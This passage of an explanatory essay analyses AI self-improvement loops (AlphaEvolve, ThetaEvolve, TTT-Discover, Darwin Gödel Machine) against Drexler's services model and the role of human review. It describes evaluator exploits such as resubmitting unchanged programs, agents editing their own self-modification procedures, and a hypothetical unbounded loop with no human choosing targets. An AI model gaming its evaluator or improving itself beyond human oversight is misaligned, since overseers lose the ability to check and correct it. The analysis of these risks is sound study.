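Further progress has to come from other parts of the training process. If each new gain cuts the remaining time by 1%, halving that time takes 69 gains, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At one gain a month, that would take almost six years, though a company can work on many parts at once.

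These gains are not yet recursive. For that, more efficient training has to lead to a better Gemini, which then has to find further savings that the old one would miss. Suppose each saving leads to another one r times as large. If r is below 1, a first saving of 1% leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) percent. With r = 0.1, the total is 1.11%. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. Google has not published the data needed to calculate r, but a model trained with 1% more computation is unlikely to be noticeably better at writing kernels, so r is probably small for this gain. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take on the order of months.

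Some other gains may be larger. In a model already in use on graphics processors (GPUs), AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, by 32%, and the code before and after it by 15%. The white paper does not give the kernel's share of the total running time, so the same calculation is not possible here. In their 2026 post, Novikov and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, which equals all 69 of the 1% gains combined. But Klarna's model had probably received far less tuning than Gemini, and the first round of tuning usually brings the largest gains.

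### Circuits for the next chip

In a result from 2025, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use for matrix multiplication. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit's description in Verilog, the standard language for hardware design, but the search found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues report that the software that later turns such descriptions into physical circuits independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

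A post by Novikov and colleagues reports that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. He may mean a different circuit from the one that had unused bits removed, since that change hardly seems counterintuitive, but the post doesn't specify which one. The post is good evidence that chip designers now use the loop routinely, but it gives no figures for speed, area or power, so it is weak evidence of how much they gain.

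The feedback loop through chips is also slow. Designing a chip can take years, and a better circuit helps AlphaEvolve only after Google has manufactured the chip, installed it and used it to train or run a new model.

### Who carries an improvement to the next system

The kernel result had to pass through several hands before it could affect AlphaEvolve itself.

| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Choose the kernel, collect matrix shapes and write the evaluator | Google's engineers |
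| Find a better rule for tile sizes | AlphaEvolve |
| Put the rule into the software that trains Gemini | Google's engineers |
| Train and release the next Gemini | Google's model developers |
| Make the new Gemini the proposer | Google, or a user who picks the model |

These decisions matter to the services model because AlphaEvolve's code does nothing until somebody installs it, so people have time to test it in ways the evaluator did not. Before Google adopted AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in its data centers, engineers tried the rule on recent workloads that the search had never seen. After the rollout, they measured whether the simulated savings were real. People can also read and debug the code, which is partly why Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for this job. The rule is only a few lines long, and a trained neural network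 would have been much harder to check.

People also choose what to improve next. When the kernel search ended, AlphaEvolve did not select another slow kernel to work on. A series of bounded runs can add up to years of steady improvement, but the aim that connects them is Google's and is not part of the loop.

Drexler does not require human approval at every step. A heading in section 24 of his report places guidance and monitoring "outside the central AI R&D loop". By that standard, Google could install new kernels automatically after they pass a test and still follow his model, as long as people watched the process and could stop it.

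There is currently little to gain from removing people from the loop. Suppose a new generation of Gemini takes six months, and engineers spend two weeks of that reviewing AlphaEvolve's contributions. Dropping the review would shorten the cycle by about 8%. As the other steps get faster, the same two weeks would take up a larger share of the cycle, and the review would become harder to defend.

Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct connection as "a natural next step". Through distillation, developers could train the next Gemini to produce, without a long search, the kind of answers that the present one finds only with AlphaEvolve's help. A faster kernel makes the next model cheaper, but distillation would make it more capable at the loop's own task, so the r in the series above could be considerably larger. A flaw in an evaluator would also have wider effects, because the next model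 might learn the exploit along with the useful programs.

### Training the proposer during the search

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) adds reinforcement learning to OpenEvolve, so that the proposer's weights change during a run. At each step, the system picks 32 parent programs, asks the proposer for 16 new versions of each, and scores all 512 with the evaluator. It then adjusts the proposer's weights to make it more likely to write programs like those that scored well compared with others from the same prompt, and less likely to write programs like the rest.

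The model was small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, but it packed 26 circles into a square with radii summing to 2.6359831, compared with 2.6358628 for AlphaEvolve and 2.6359828 for ShinkaEvolve. The evolved program also finds its packing in about 3 seconds, while ShinkaEvolve's takes about 75. A second record, on the first autocorrelation inequality, is less impressive because the search started from AlphaEvolve's best solution and improved it only slightly, from 1.503164 to 1.503133 (lower is better). In a run without retraining that started from a random solution, the same model reached only 1.5068.

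The small model also beat AlphaEvolve at circle packing with its weights frozen, so the record did not depend on retraining. The benefit of retraining was clearer in a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose best packing scored 2.52 after 200 steps with retraining and 2.25 after 600 steps without it.

Wang and colleagues write that users must design an "unhackable evaluator", and their own setup shows why this is difficult. When a model is near the best known result, almost every change makes the program worse, so the safest way to earn a high reward is to return the best program unchanged. They therefore gave a negative score to any program that matched one already in the database. They also kept OpenEvolve's rule that circles may overlap by up to a millionth. The best score under that rule was 2.6359857, slightly above the record they could claim after shrinking the circles to remove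 the overlaps. That difference is tiny, but it is larger than the gap between the best scores with and without retraining. In another problem, they corrected typos in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers had published, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

The most important result for the services model is that training on circle packing produced both a circle-packing program and a proposer that was better at evolving programs in general. After 150 steps of this training, the researchers froze the smaller model and used it on other problems. It did better on average than the original model, and often as well as models trained on those problems. ThetaEvolve therefore drops Drexler's separation of development from use, and if somebody keeps the trained model, the result is no longer limited to the task either.

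Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use the same basic idea in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, but they want only one excellent solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains an open OpenAI model of about 120 billion parameters for 50 steps, with 512 attempts at each step. A typical run costs around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, which suits a system that will face the same kind of task many times. A search for a record needs only one outstanding attempt, and the others can all be bad. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose 63 attempts score 1.0 and one scores 1.1. The average is 1.0016, so the best attempt barely raises it. With β = 50, the best attempt gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of each other attempt, or about 70% of the total. The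 method adjusts β during training, because a high value at the start makes training unstable.

It also chooses which earlier solution to build on based on the best result each has led to so far, with a bonus for solutions the search has rarely built on.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
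| GPU kernel on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | None listed | 2,198 μs |
| The same kernel on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | None listed | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | None listed | 0.71 |

On the Erdős problem, the improvement over AlphaEvolve is more than ten times AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human record. The kernel results matter because fast GPU kernels help make AI cheaper to train and run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with the same number of attempts, but they caution that its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer, so the comparison probably favors their method.

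An invalid solution received no reward, and outside experts or contest organizers reviewed the solutions. Such checks are more important here than in a loop with fixed model weights. If one attempt in the example above had reached 1.1 through a flaw in the evaluator, 70% of the weight in that training step would have gone to the exploit, and the model would have become more likely to repeat it.

TTT-Discover also drops the separation of development from use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that there is "no separate deployment phase". But it is easier to bound than ThetaEvolve, because the model is only a means to the solution and the training changes a small set of added weights that the user can delete afterwards. One of Drexler's headings, "Optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task", describes such a run rather well.

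Finding new results doesn't always require retraining a model. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve with frozen commercial models. They tried to place as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. They determined the exact maximum for three grid sizes, spending $15 to $30 on each size they tried. They also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, though they knew of no earlier bounds to compare them with, and they fell short of the known maximum on three of the seven sizes where it had already been established. The problems are too different from TTT-Discover's for a comparison, but a loop that keeps a model's development separate from its use can evidently still produce new mathematics at low cost.

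### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes the code around the model, such as the tools it can use and the order of its steps.

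The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its failures on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well. A version enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. Low-scoring versions can stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on them.

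The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. A separate run raised the score on a second benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human engineer might have thought of, such as replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

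Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents improved themselves or improved only because a model kept suggesting features. They had the original agent write every new version, and progress leveled off early. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying agents than the original.

Most of what the agents learned seems to be general, rather than tricks for one benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the underlying model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But a coding benchmark does not measure everything people want from an agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, the process could make a problem worse with every generation.

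This design also drops the separation of development from use, because one program both solves the tasks and builds its successor. But it keeps more of Drexler's model than its name suggests. Each version is a fixed piece of software that people can inspect, and it is tested before it can produce another. The agents could not change the rules for the archive or for choosing parents.

Later systems have dropped some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents and Gödel Agent among systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Tests used to approve Live-SWE-Agent before a job therefore do not cover the version that finishes the job.

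### Distributed progress or an open-ended process

These developments are compatible with two different views of where such loops lead. On the first view, they are what Drexler predicted, and the gains are spread over many tools and organizations. AlphaEvolve improves a kernel, engineers use the kernel to train Gemini, and a payments company uses the same service to train its own model. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) mention optimizing the training architecture of a large AI model as an example of a hard problem that such a search could help with. University researchers speed up GPU kernels with an open model and publish their code.

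On the second view, each run is bounded but the series of runs is not. Suppose Google wrote a script that found the slowest kernel, started an AlphaEvolve run, installed the result if it passed the tests, trained the next model and made that model the new proposer. Every part would still have one task, a budget and a deadline, but the whole would have no end date, and no person would have chosen its latest target. Drexler allowed for something like this when he warned about tightly coupled research components, and he concedes in a heading in section 14 of his report that AI services "could facilitate the development of dangerous AGI agents".

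The published facts about AlphaEvolve's work at Google fit the first view better. The measured gains are small, the cycle takes months, and people choose the targets and install the results. ThetaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to the second, mainly because of what their developers want to do next. Wang and colleagues would like to use ThetaEvolve to train one model on many problems, in an environment that changes along with the model. Zhang and colleagues propose letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the script that trains its own language model, and letting the set of tasks evolve too. If somebody combined these proposals, the weights would carry over from run to run and neither the tasks nor the test would stay fixed, so little would remain of the bounded task that made the loop a service.

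The speed of the cycle also limits what people can check. Engineers can review a new kernel in the months between two generations of Gemini. ThetaEvolve changes its model after every 512 programs, and nobody could usefully approve each change, because reading the new weights would reveal very little. People therefore have to do their checking before the run, when they write the evaluator, and afterwards, when they decide whether to keep or delete the trained model.
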